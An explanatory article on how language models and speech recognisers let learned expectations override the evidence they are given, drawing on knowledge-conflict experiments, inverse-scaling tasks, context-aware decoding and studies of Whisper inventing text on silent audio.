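# When a model's learned priors override the evidence in front of it, and how far AI-generated records can be relied on

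## What a prior is, what counts as evidence, and what a record is for

AI systems now write many of the documents that institutions rely on to establish what happened, including interview transcripts, notes of medical consultations, meeting minutes, police reports and accounts of software agents' work. An AI-generated record is any such document whose wording a model produced. Both the evidence and the model's prior shape that wording. The evidence is the input that the record should describe, such as a recording, a page image, a conversation or a log. The prior is what the model learned from its training data to expect before it received that input.

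The evidence and the prior usually favour the same words, but not when a speech recogniser receives a recording in which nobody speaks. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, often outputs "thank you" for such recordings. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that this phrase made up about a quarter of the text Whisper invented when run on sounds without speech. Nothing in the audio supports the phrase, so it must come from the prior.

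Prior override is an error in which the output follows the model's expectation where the evidence contradicts it or does not address the point. It is one of several causes of hallucination, a wider term for any output content that the evidence does not support. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses "hallucination" more broadly still, to include factual errors and contradictions, and traces it to training data, training methods and the way a model generates text.

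### How a model writes from an input

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a very large collection of text. For example, a model trained on medical notes gives "allergies" a high probability after "the patient has no known", whether or not the patient has any. To write, the software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until it picks a special token that marks the end.

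A transcriber works in the same way with one more input. An encoder converts the audio into lists of numbers. A decoder combines those numbers with the words already written and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With a page image in place of the audio, the system reads scans; with the text of a conversation, it writes summaries. If x is the input and y the output, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, then

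$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

which is the logarithm of the form that Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, give for speech recognisers. Every term contains both the input and the words already written. A token can therefore score well because the audio supports it, or because it follows naturally from the previous words, and the sum keeps no account of which. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) calls these two modes evidence-backed and prior-only generation. It treats both as necessary and locates the failure in passing off the second as the first.

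### Bayes' rule and the rare drug name

Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

Here p(y) is the prior, the probability of the words before the input is considered. The likelihood, p(x|y), is the probability of this exact sound if someone had said those words. Older speech recognisers had a separate component for each factor, and the 1995 paper *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models* uses "language model" as the name for the prior.

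Current recognisers are single networks with no such division, so for them the formula is an idealisation. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, point out that computing a network's prior exactly would mean summing over every possible sound. They approximated this prior, which they call the internal language model, by setting the acoustic part of the network to zero and reading the output. When they moved a recogniser to unfamiliar material, they added a language model suited to that material and subtracted the internal one, which had been causing errors. This cut the word error rate (substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken) by up to 15.5% compared with adding the new model alone.

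In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) apply the same rule to text models, but caution that a model can behave as if it combined a prior and a likelihood without computing them. They also explain that the prior matters even when the input fully determines the answer, because the model's estimate of the likelihood is imperfect. That estimate leaves several candidates plausible, and the prior favors the more probable text. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, decoded a simple letter cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one.

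Suppose a doctor dictates a rare drug name that sounds much like a common one. The recording is slightly blurred, but its sound is three times as probable if the doctor said the rare name. The recogniser's prior, which it holds before using the audio, makes the common name 20 times as probable as the rare one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, giving the common name a weight of 20 × 1 = 20 and the rare name a weight of 1 × 3 = 3. The common name therefore has a probability of 20/23, or about 87%, and the recogniser writes the wrong drug even though the audio alone favoured the right one. Only a recording that favoured the rare name by more than 20 to 1 would have reversed the result. A decoder that always picks the most probable token prints the same word at 87% as at 99.9%, so the transcript doesn't show that the recogniser gave the rare name a 13% probability.

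If the recording is so poor that the sound is equally probable under every candidate, the likelihood is the same for all y and cancels. This leaves p(y|x) = p(y), so the output depends only on the prior. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit for text in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In their account, when a prompt does not help to separate two candidates, the odds between them depend only on how often each appeared in training.

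Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains Whisper's output on silence in these terms. The explanation needs refining, because silence does carry information. An ideal recogniser would treat it as strong evidence that nobody spoke and return an empty transcript. But a network can only use that evidence if its training included examples of silence. Zolkepli notes that the speech collections behind several of Whisper's successors contain almost none, because their compilers kept only the stretches where someone is talking.

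### Why a good prior still fails on rare events

The prior is still useful. People shrink pronouns to a single vowel, talk over traffic and speak with accents that the training data barely covers, and a recogniser without expectations could do little with such speech. The drug example also shows the benefit across many patients. Suppose there are 2,100 dictated mentions, 2,000 of the common drug and 100 of the rare one, and the blurred sound occurs in 10% of the common mentions and 30% of the rare ones. There are then 200 blurred recordings of the common name and 30 of the rare name. The recogniser gets 200 of these 230 right by writing the common name every time, while a rule that followed the sound alone would get 30 right.

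If every clear recording comes out correctly, the error rate over the whole set is 30 in 2,100, or 1.4%. For the rare drug it is 30%, and all the errors affect patients who take it.

Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, found the same pattern when they ran speech recognisers on LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading audiobooks aloud. One recogniser missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones, those that occur less than about once in three million words. For 54% of all the words it missed, at least one of two other recognisers wrote the right word from the same recording. This suggests the sound was often clear enough to identify the word, although a lucky guess from context would give the same result.

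Huber and Waibel ran a more direct test by changing the model's expectations and leaving the audio alone. On nearly 48 hours of YouTube speech, a version of Whisper had an overall word error rate of 5.79% but an error rate of 48.07% on rare words. When they added a component that accepts a list of words to expect and gave it the rare words in each utterance, the error rate on those words fell to 5.73%. This result makes the method look better than it is, because the list contained only right answers. On recordings of company earnings calls, they instead supplied 250 irrelevant words and left out the relevant ones, and the rare-word error rate rose from 18.73% to 28.98%. Most of the errors that the irrelevant words added were insertions of listed words that nobody had said.

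An average error rate hides this kind of failure because rare words make up a small part of any text. In *MedWER*, Behling (2026) found that medical terms made up 2.70% of the words in a set of mock primary-care consultations. A transcriber could replace each of those terms with a wrong word, get everything else right, and still have an error rate below 3%. Behling gives the example of a transcript that is 95% correct but swaps one drug for another.

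The same is true of events. A clinical note matters most for recording the one allergy or refusal of treatment, and a police report for recording the moment when the encounter stopped being routine. When everything went as expected, a model could often write an acceptable record from its prior alone, and few people would ever need to consult that record.

### Errors that look alike on the page

Sentences in a record can be wrong for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Barański and colleagues distinguish hallucination from mishearing, in which software transcribes ambiguous sounds as the wrong words. Software can also attribute real words to the wrong speaker or source. For example, a program drafting a police report picked up a film playing in the background and recorded that an officer had turned into a frog.

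*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives examples of several other kinds. The researchers used CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper designed to hallucinate less, to transcribe five-minute extracts of conversation from thirteen young men with West Yorkshire and East Midlands accents. They then compared its transcripts with their own corrected versions.

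| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior override | The written words fit the evidence worse than the right ones, or there is no evidence | "I don't know- pop culture is-" becomes "I don't know what pop culture is" (Harrington and colleagues) |
| Mishearing | The written words fit the sound about as well as the spoken ones, or better | "the sky" becomes "this guy" (Barański and colleagues) |
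| Wrong attribution | Real words go to the wrong speaker or source | A doctor's question appears as the patient's statement |
| Omission | Something that matters is missing | Eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words, disappear (Harrington and colleagues) |
| Error in the source | The record matches its source, and the source is wrong | A patient misremembers a dose |

Prior override and mishearing differ in degree, because the prior contributes to every choice of word. Harrington and colleagues found that 31.5% of the substitutions in their data sounded little or nothing like what the speaker had said ("disabled kids" became "several kids"), and they suggest that the system was favouring a predictable sentence over the sound. These substitutions are the clearest candidates for prior override. But the drug name in the worked example would count as a sound-alike, so classifying errors by sound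 probably misses some cases. Distinguishing override from mishearing requires the recording as well as the transcript, or an experiment like Huber and Waibel's that changes the expectations and keeps the audio fixed.

For someone relying on the record, how plausible an error looks matters more than what caused it. Errors made up around 10% of the transcripts, and 26.5% of the substitutions made sense in context and resembled the spoken sounds but changed the meaning. There were roughly 210 such substitutions in 65 minutes of speech, or about three a minute. In one example, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". Harrington and colleagues also set aside 69 passages that they could not make out even after repeated listening. The system wrote words for 57 of them and dropped the other 12 without marking the gap.

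Errors already in the source concern truth, while the other four kinds concern faithfulness, which is whether an output agrees with its source. If a patient says 50 milligrams but means 15, a faithful transcript reads 50. A model that wrote 15 because it is the usual dose would give the correct dose but misreport what the patient said.

### Transcripts, summaries and logs

Whether a change counts as an error depends on what the record is for. A verbatim transcript should preserve the words as spoken, including the false starts and hesitations that a readable transcript leaves out on purpose. About 30% of the deletions that Harrington and colleagues counted fell at false starts or hesitations. Such deletions are harmless in meeting notes but may not be in the transcript of a police interview, where a hesitation before an answer can become a point of dispute.

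A summary is meant to leave things out and reword what remains, so it should be judged by whether it kept what matters and whether it added anything. Many systems make the summary from an automatic transcript, so transcription errors can pass into it. Harrington and colleagues give the example of Justice Transcribe, which the UK Ministry of Justice uses for probation meetings, and warn that in systems of this type a person may check only the summary.

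An execution log is a list of an AI agent's actions that the surrounding software writes as they occur, recording each command, when it ran, and what it returned. The log can be incomplete if the software does not capture some kinds of action, but expectations about how such tasks usually go do not affect its wording, because the software generates it automatically. An agent's self-report is its own written account of what it did. Even when it is laid out like a log, it is a summary, so the agent's priors can override the evidence when it writes one, as with any other summary.

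Auditors, courts and later readers use these documents differently. An auditor needs to trace each statement to an entry made at the time and to establish that no entries are missing, which a summary cannot show. A court may need the exact words and who said them, and the opposing party needs a way to challenge both. Under the rule set out in CustomsMobile's *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content*, US federal courts can accept a summary to prove what voluminous recordings contain, but the party offering it must make the originals or duplicates available to the other side.

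People who read a record later are often the least able to check it. A doctor who opens a note a year after the consultation was not in the room and may have no recording to consult. The doctor has little use for a verbatim transcript and mainly needs the unusual facts, with a mark wherever the source was unclear. Prior override removes those facts and replaces them with what an experienced reader would expect.

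## When language models keep what they learned and disregard the text they are given

To test whether a language model passes on an unexpected fact, researchers choose a question it can answer from its training, give it a passage with a different answer, and count how often it gives each answer. They call the disagreement between the passage and the model's prior a knowledge conflict. Text makes for a cleaner test than audio or images because the model receives the exact words, so if the passage says "London" and the model outputs "Paris", unclear input cannot be the cause.

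### Swapped names and invented passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answer was a name, a date or a number, each paired with a passage containing the answer. They replaced every mention of the answer in the passage, usually with something of the same kind. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

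They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage, and summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here p_o is the share of answers that repeat the original and p_s is the share that match the substitute. A model that always followed the passage would score 0. The ratio excludes the many answers that match neither. For example, the model answered "the oiled bird" when the passage had been edited to say that "El Pollo Loco" (Spanish for "the crazy chicken") means "Chile".

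Longpre and colleagues mainly used T5, a text-generating network, which they trained further on collections of questions and answers. It gave the original answer up to 75% of the time after training on news questions, and up to 20% after training on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries. Familiarity accounted for much of the variation. For the model trained on Natural Questions, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from below 15% at 60 million parameters (the model's internal numbers) to at least 50% at 11 billion. The model learned to rely less on the passages when those used in training often lacked the answer.

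If a test changes only the answer's name in a passage, the rest of the passage still describes the original answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a sentence that names London as the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. Given that sentence, ChatGPT answered Washington. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting each false answer. They used a second model to check that each passage supported its answer, and dropped questions on which the tested model's own answer was unstable.

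When given only the invented passage, ChatGPT had a memorisation ratio of 3.7% and GPT-4 had one of 8.9%. Xie and colleagues also gave the same models the swapped-name passages, and the models mostly kept their original answers. Since the models were the same, the difference must come from the passages. Some of what looked like disregard for the text in the 2021 results may therefore have been a response to text that did not make sense.

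The ratios rose again, to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4, when the researchers supplied one passage for each answer. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. ChatGPT's figure is weak evidence for that, because a model with no preference would split evenly between the two answers. GPT-4's figure is stronger evidence, particularly since its ratio was still 50.3% when two of the three passages supported the other answer.

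### What the 2026 experiments found

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that earlier results seemed to disagree because researchers had compared three different situations, or regimes. In the first, the model receives a single text and a question, and the coherence of the text matters most. In the second, the text competes with a second source or with an answer the model has already given, and how well the model knows the fact matters most. In the third, the instruction specifies which source to use, and this outweighs everything else.

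To test this, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions about films, books and similar subjects. The contradicting text was a single confident sentence that gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the text. "Obscure" and "famous" are the bottom and top thirds of the questions, ranked by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The last two columns come from a separate run with 100 questions.

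| Model | Text alone: obscure | Text alone: famous | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: famous | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
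| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 100 | 50.6 |

Four of the five models followed a single text 94% to 100% of the time, however famous the subject. These figures somewhat overstate how readily a text displaces knowledge, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a text, so in many cases there was no correct answer to displace. Questions about famous subjects are a fairer test, and on those only Llama often kept its original answer.

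For the middle pair of columns, Jeripity Venkata placed the model's earlier answer in the conversation and then introduced the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In this setup, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the text on famous subjects only about 71% of the time. DeepSeek's rates fell furthest, partly because a quarter of its replies gave neither answer. Telling a model in a single message what it had said before had much less effect on Claude and almost none on GPT-5.5, so the full effect depends on the earlier answer appearing as a turn of the conversation.

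Someone who asks a model to write a record normally tells it to use only the source, and every model in the tests followed the text when given that instruction. This is good evidence that current models can copy a plainly stated fact that contradicts their training. But one sentence that directly answers one question is much easier to follow than an hour of conversation in which the fact comes up once. Jeripity Venkata also cites Hagström and colleagues (2025), who showed that results from artificial conflicts do not reliably carry over to real documents.

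Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, used longer documents and newer models. To address the problem of missing knowledge, they kept only 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five of their models could answer correctly at least 80% of the time without help. A language model then wrote a credible document supporting a wrong answer to each question. In multiple-choice tests, the models chose the document's answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the others.

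Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two models with publicly available weights often mentioned the conflict in their written reasoning but left it out of the answer. On realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the document, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. The models themselves rated plausibility, so an expert might rate some claims differently.

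When a model writes a record, it should copy a source's mistake and mark it as doubtful. The results of Luo and colleagues suggest that models usually copy such mistakes without marking them, and that they don't mark the errors a reader is least likely to spot.

### When the prior wins

A current model usually follows the text it is given when that text is plausible and no other source competes with it. Models disregard the text in favor of what they learned in training more often under the following conditions.

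**Implausible passages.** When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date in a passage with a name, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Luo and colleagues found that models were least likely to adopt the claims in FaithEval, a set of tests that includes absurd statements. In the three-regime study, Llama also disregarded some absurd sentences, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US politician Rand Paul. Disregarding such text is sensible when the aim is to answer correctly, but it is a fault when the model is keeping a record, because records have to include unlikely events.

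**Familiar facts.** Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models a false sentence about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. The 47,299 prompts covered 218 countries, with many false capitals for each. On average, the models gave the real capital 30% of the time. The figure was 58% for official languages and 7% for company founders, largely because the smaller models did not know the founders. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often. These rates are well above those in the three-regime study, probably because capitals are among the best-known facts and many of the 31 models are small or old.

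However, familiarity does not always predict when a model will keep what it learned. In 17 of the 31 models, the remembered capital came out clearly more often for countries that people write about more. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not show this pattern, perhaps because it had trained on so much text that it knew the rare countries equally well. How stable a fact is may also matter. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in experiments on changing and disputed facts, another measure predicted persuasion better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata identifies this measure as how changeable the fact is, and says models are harder to persuade about facts that change. But in the three-regime study, where most facts were stable, popularity was predictive and the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry had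 no predictive value.

**Competing sources.** Xie and colleagues found that models rely more on their priors when two passages disagree, and that the order of the passages also matters. PaLM 2, a Google model, had a memorisation ratio of 38.6% when the passage supporting its own answer came first and 72.2% when it came second. A file with both an old medication list and today's change to it contains the same kind of conflict. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes a related experiment in which Chen and colleagues (2022) gave models several passages, some edited so that they no longer supported any answer. The models largely ignored the edits and output a likely-looking name from the passages. A model can therefore repeat words from its source and still misreport what the source establishes.

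Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence fixed and replaced the plain question after it with an opening such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer by 95 percentage points. Replacing the bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models.

A claim's phrasing also affects whether a model accepts it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested 18 models. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive forms. Hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief were among the least. People hedge a great deal in meetings and consultations, so much of what they say is in the forms least likely to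 persuade a model. Du and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions were less swayed by the text than models without that training. Fouilhé and colleagues found no consistent effect, as such training raised reliance on memory in one version of the Ministral family and lowered it in the Qwen3 family.

Xie and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant passages and allowed them to answer "uncertain". With one such passage, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time, gave its remembered answer 9.8% of the time and gave an unrelated answer 18.2% of the time. Llama2-7B, a small model, gave an unrelated answer 92.4% of the time. These are 2023 models, but the experiment shows why forms and templates carry a risk, since a model may fill in a box even when the conversation supplied no answer for it.

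**Redefined words.** Contracts and technical documents often give an ordinary word a special meaning. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measured how much the ordinary meaning interferes with a model's use of the special one. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer was "forest", while the ordinary meaning suggested "hospital". A control prompt gave the same definition to a word with no strong association to either answer, such as "class". Wang compared how strongly the model preferred "forest" to "hospital" in the two prompts.

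The familiar meaning weakened the preference for the defined answer in all 11 models that Wang tested, reducing the odds in its favour by a factor of about 4 to 15 on average, depending on the model. Interference was greater where the ordinary association was stronger, except when the prompt defined a word as its opposite. The interference often did not change the answer. In the "doctor" example, one model still strongly preferred "forest", but less strongly than in the control. A test that counts wrong answers would miss this effect, although the weaker preference leaves less margin for any further difficulty.

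### Tasks built to trigger a strong prior

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winning tasks and attribute four of them to strong priors. Three of those four involve copying or following a text:

| Task | What the prompt requires | Correct continuation | Habitual continuation |
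|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its typing error | "prios" | "priors" |
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | "heavy" | "fonder" |
| Redefine | Treat π as 462 and give its first digit | 4 | 3 |

People found these tasks easy, and human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every example they saw. Most models did worse as they got larger. On Redefine, the largest model in every family scored below the smallest. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that Memo Trap is flawed, because a model that wrote "fonder" might have been starting a longer ending that reached "heavy" later.

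Of the three papers, Resisting Correction tests the task closest to making a record, which is repeating text that contains an error. Small models usually copied the error, while larger ones more often corrected it. Training models to follow instructions made this worse in two model families, even though the instruction was to repeat the text. A transcript or quotation with unmarked corrections reads better than an accurate one, so a reader has no reason to suspect it.

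Later models do better, particularly when they write out their reasoning before answering. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the tasks for Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with varying amounts of reasoning. More reasoning improved all three models on Resisting Correction. On Redefine it helped Sonnet 4 and made little difference to the others. On Memo Trap it helped o3 and o4-mini, but Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. The prize results are therefore best read as evidence of how performance changed with size in models from 2023 and earlier, and they do not show that today's largest models are the worst at copying.

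### What happens inside the network

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head can copy "London" from the passage to the place where the answer is about to appear. Feed-forward blocks process one position at a time and supply much of what the model learned about the world. The model depends on copying by attention heads when its answer follows the passage, and more on facts from the feed-forward blocks when it answers from memory.

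Jeripity Venkata summarises experiments by Sun and colleagues (2025) that traced unsupported answers to two failures. Some attention heads that copy from the context did not retain the information they copied, and some feed-forward blocks added stored knowledge that overwrote the context. Causal tests supported both findings. Jeripity Venkata also reports that Jin and colleagues (2024) found "memory heads" that mainly promote the remembered answer and "context heads" that mainly promote the one in the text.

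Switching off the memory heads is not a reliable repair. Fouilhé and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2025) found heads switching between the two roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, so a head's label describes what it did on a particular set of prompts. Altering one head does not reliably steer a model towards either source, and the effects of altering several do not simply add up.

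Fouilhé and colleagues also examined at which layer the choice between the answers becomes visible. They converted the network's state after each layer into scores for the next token and compared the scores for the remembered capital and the false one. In every model family, the two scores separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

Wang's experiments with redefined words show that a network has to keep the new meaning attached to the word as well as suppress the old one. In five small models, on prompts that defined a word as its opposite, Wang copied internal states from the control prompt into the conflicting one at three places: the defined word, its new meaning, and the later mention of the word. This restored between 92% and 106% of the preference that the conflict had removed. When Wang took the state for the new meaning from an unrelated example instead, the familiar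 answer's score still fell, but the correct answer's score fell much further, and less of the preference returned.

### Subtracting the prior while the model writes

Longpre and colleagues reduced override by adding passages with substituted answers to the training set, which cut the memorisation ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unedited questions of unfamiliar kinds rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. A user who cannot retrain a model but can read its token scores can instead change how the software picks each token.

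Context-aware decoding runs the model twice at each step, once with the passage and once without it, and combines the results:

$$p(y) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+a)\,\text{logit}(y \mid c, x) - a\,\text{logit}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here c is the passage, x is the question and any words already written, and y is a candidate for the next token. A logit is a token's raw score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 gives ordinary output. The run without the passage shows what the model would write from its prior, and the formula gives extra weight to tokens that the passage made more likely. Subtracting an internal language model in speech recognition uses the same idea.

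Suppose the passage names London as the capital of France. "Paris" scores 3 with the passage and 4 without it, while "London" scores 2.5 and 0. Ordinary decoding picks "Paris", with a probability of 62% if these are the only candidates. With a = 1 the adjusted scores are:

- Paris: 2 × 3 − 4 = 2
- London: 2 × 2.5 − 0 = 5

"London" now has a probability of about 95%. The passage lowered the score of "Paris" by 1 and raised the score of "London" by 2.5, and the formula amplifies both changes. In this example, any value of a above 1/7 would make "London" more probable than "Paris".

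Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, apply an equivalent formula to instructions. Their second run removes the instruction and leaves the text that triggers the habit. For Redefine, that means asking for the first digit of π without the new definition. They justify the subtraction by treating the model's output as a weighted product of two distributions, one that takes account of the whole prompt and one that follows the local habit:

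$$p_M \propto p_C^{\gamma}\, p_L^{1-\gamma}$$

Solving for p_C, the distribution that uses the whole prompt, gives the decoding formula with a = (1 − γ)/γ. Setting a = 1 is therefore right when the two distributions have equal weight. Nobody knows γ for a given input, so users have to choose a by trial and error.

Douglas and colleagues tested the method on 11 models, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral, and on four tasks, three of them from the Inverse Scaling Prize. It improved results in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task, with a median gain of 40 percentage points. The models are older and the tasks were designed to expose the problem, so the gain could be much smaller for a current model working with ordinary documents.

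The second run roughly doubles the computation for each token. Someone must also decide which part of the prompt to remove, which is harder when instructions and evidence are mixed. The method has no effect if the network has lost the evidence altogether, because the two runs give the same scores and there is no difference to amplify.

A large a also amplifies noise. Suppose a third, irrelevant word scores −1 with the passage and −8 without it. Ordinary decoding would give it a probability of about 1%. With a = 1, its adjusted score is 2 × (−1) + 8 = 6, which is higher than the score for "London". Douglas and colleagues note that an earlier contrastive method by Li and colleagues (2023) guards against this by limiting the choice to tokens that already score well.

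The formula also doesn't account for whether the passage is right. In the London example it replaces a true answer with a false one, which is wrong for someone who wants to know the capital of France, though correct if the task is to summarize the passage. The tests by Douglas and colleagues do not measure this problem, because the intended answer always depended on the part of the prompt that the method strengthens.

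The drawback of following the given text closely is harder to avoid when that text is itself an imperfect copy, such as an automatic transcript in which the recogniser wrote a common drug name in place of a rare one. If the rest of the conversation describes the condition that the rare drug treats, a model's medical knowledge might lead it to question or correct the name. A model that followed the transcript more closely would write a more faithful summary of it, but would carry the wrong drug into the record.

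## Speech recognition that writes words nobody said

The wrong drug name in that example replaced a word that somebody had said, but automatic transcripts also contain whole sentences that match no speech in the recording. Most research on this failure concerns Whisper, which OpenAI released for public download in September 2022. Zolkepli counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, large-v3, roughly eight times as many as for its nearest open rival. Both the network and the software around it are public, so researchers can trace how Whisper produces a sentence from a recording of an empty room.

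### From sound to text in 30-second windows

Whisper takes in exactly 30 seconds of audio at a time. The software pads shorter clips with silence, adding 28 seconds to a two-second answer. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software converts the sound into a spectrogram, which the encoder and decoder then turn into text. The spectrogram is a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds.

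The decoder's first tokens are settings, such as the language and whether to transcribe or translate. One token at this stage means the window contains no speech, and the no-speech score is the probability the decoder gives that token. After the settings, the transcript stays empty only if the decoder outputs the end marker before any word.

Radford and colleagues found the no-speech score too unreliable to use alone. Their software therefore discards a window's text only when two conditions hold:

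$$p_{\text{no speech}} > 0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x) < -1$$

The second quantity is the average log-probability of the T tokens in the text. A value of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token. Suppose the window contains only fan noise, the no-speech score is 0.9, and the decoder writes "thanks for watching" with a typical probability of 60% per token. The average is then log 0.6, or −0.51, which is above −1, so the phrase goes into the transcript despite the high no-speech score.

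The second condition preserves real speech that has a mistakenly high no-speech score, but it also preserves any invented phrase that the decoder writes with high confidence. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that invented text often meets neither condition, with high token probabilities and a low no-speech score.

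For a long recording, the software uses the decoder's timestamps to decide where the next window starts. It also gives the decoder the text of the previous window, which Radford and colleagues hoped would help with ambiguous audio. Adding the earlier text lowered the average word error rate across seven collections of long recordings from 10.2% to 10.0%, but raised the rate on clips from a late-night comedy show from 4.6% to 6.2%. Nothing marks the earlier text as right or wrong, so an invented sentence in one window becomes context for the next.

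### Subtitle phrases, speakers' names and loops

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and the accompanying transcripts. Radford and colleagues wrote filters to remove transcripts that other recognisers had produced, and inspected large sources with high error rates by hand. They found many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or did not line up with it. They removed these poor sources, but some bad pairs probably remained in such a large collection. If a subtitle file shows a credit over the closing music, that pair trains the decoder to write the credit when it receives music.

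The phrases Whisper invents suggest that its training data often paired captions with audio in which nobody was speaking. When Barański and colleagues ran it on sounds without speech, "thanks for watching" made up 10.3% of the invented outputs and "subtitles by the amara org community" 0.5%. Video presenters do say the first phrase aloud, but hardly anyone reads out the second, so the decoder almost certainly learned it from such captions.

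During development, OpenAI found that early versions of Whisper made a related error, adding speaker names that were plausible but almost always wrong. The decoder had learned to guess names because many training transcripts include them, but 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal who is speaking. OpenAI fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker names.

Repetition loops occur because the decoder builds on its own output. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a third appearance becomes more likely, and weak audio does little to counter this. OpenAI's software checks for loops by compressing the text, because repetitive text compresses well. If the text shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4, the software decodes the window again, choosing tokens with some randomness.

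Zolkepli tested Whisper without this safeguard on clips that repeated a sound a known number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, turbo, a faster version with a much smaller decoder, wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the audio contained. Large-v3 wrote too many repeats in at most 5% of clips.

These safeguards are part of OpenAI's transcription software, not the network itself. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program companies use to run models on their servers, has no settings for the no-speech, token-probability or compression thresholds. Two products that use the same network can therefore transcribe the same recording differently.

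### Invented sentences in recorded interviews

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside test on real speech. It used 13,140 segments, averaging about 10 seconds, from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and a comparison group who do not. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to speak. The interviewees talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures.

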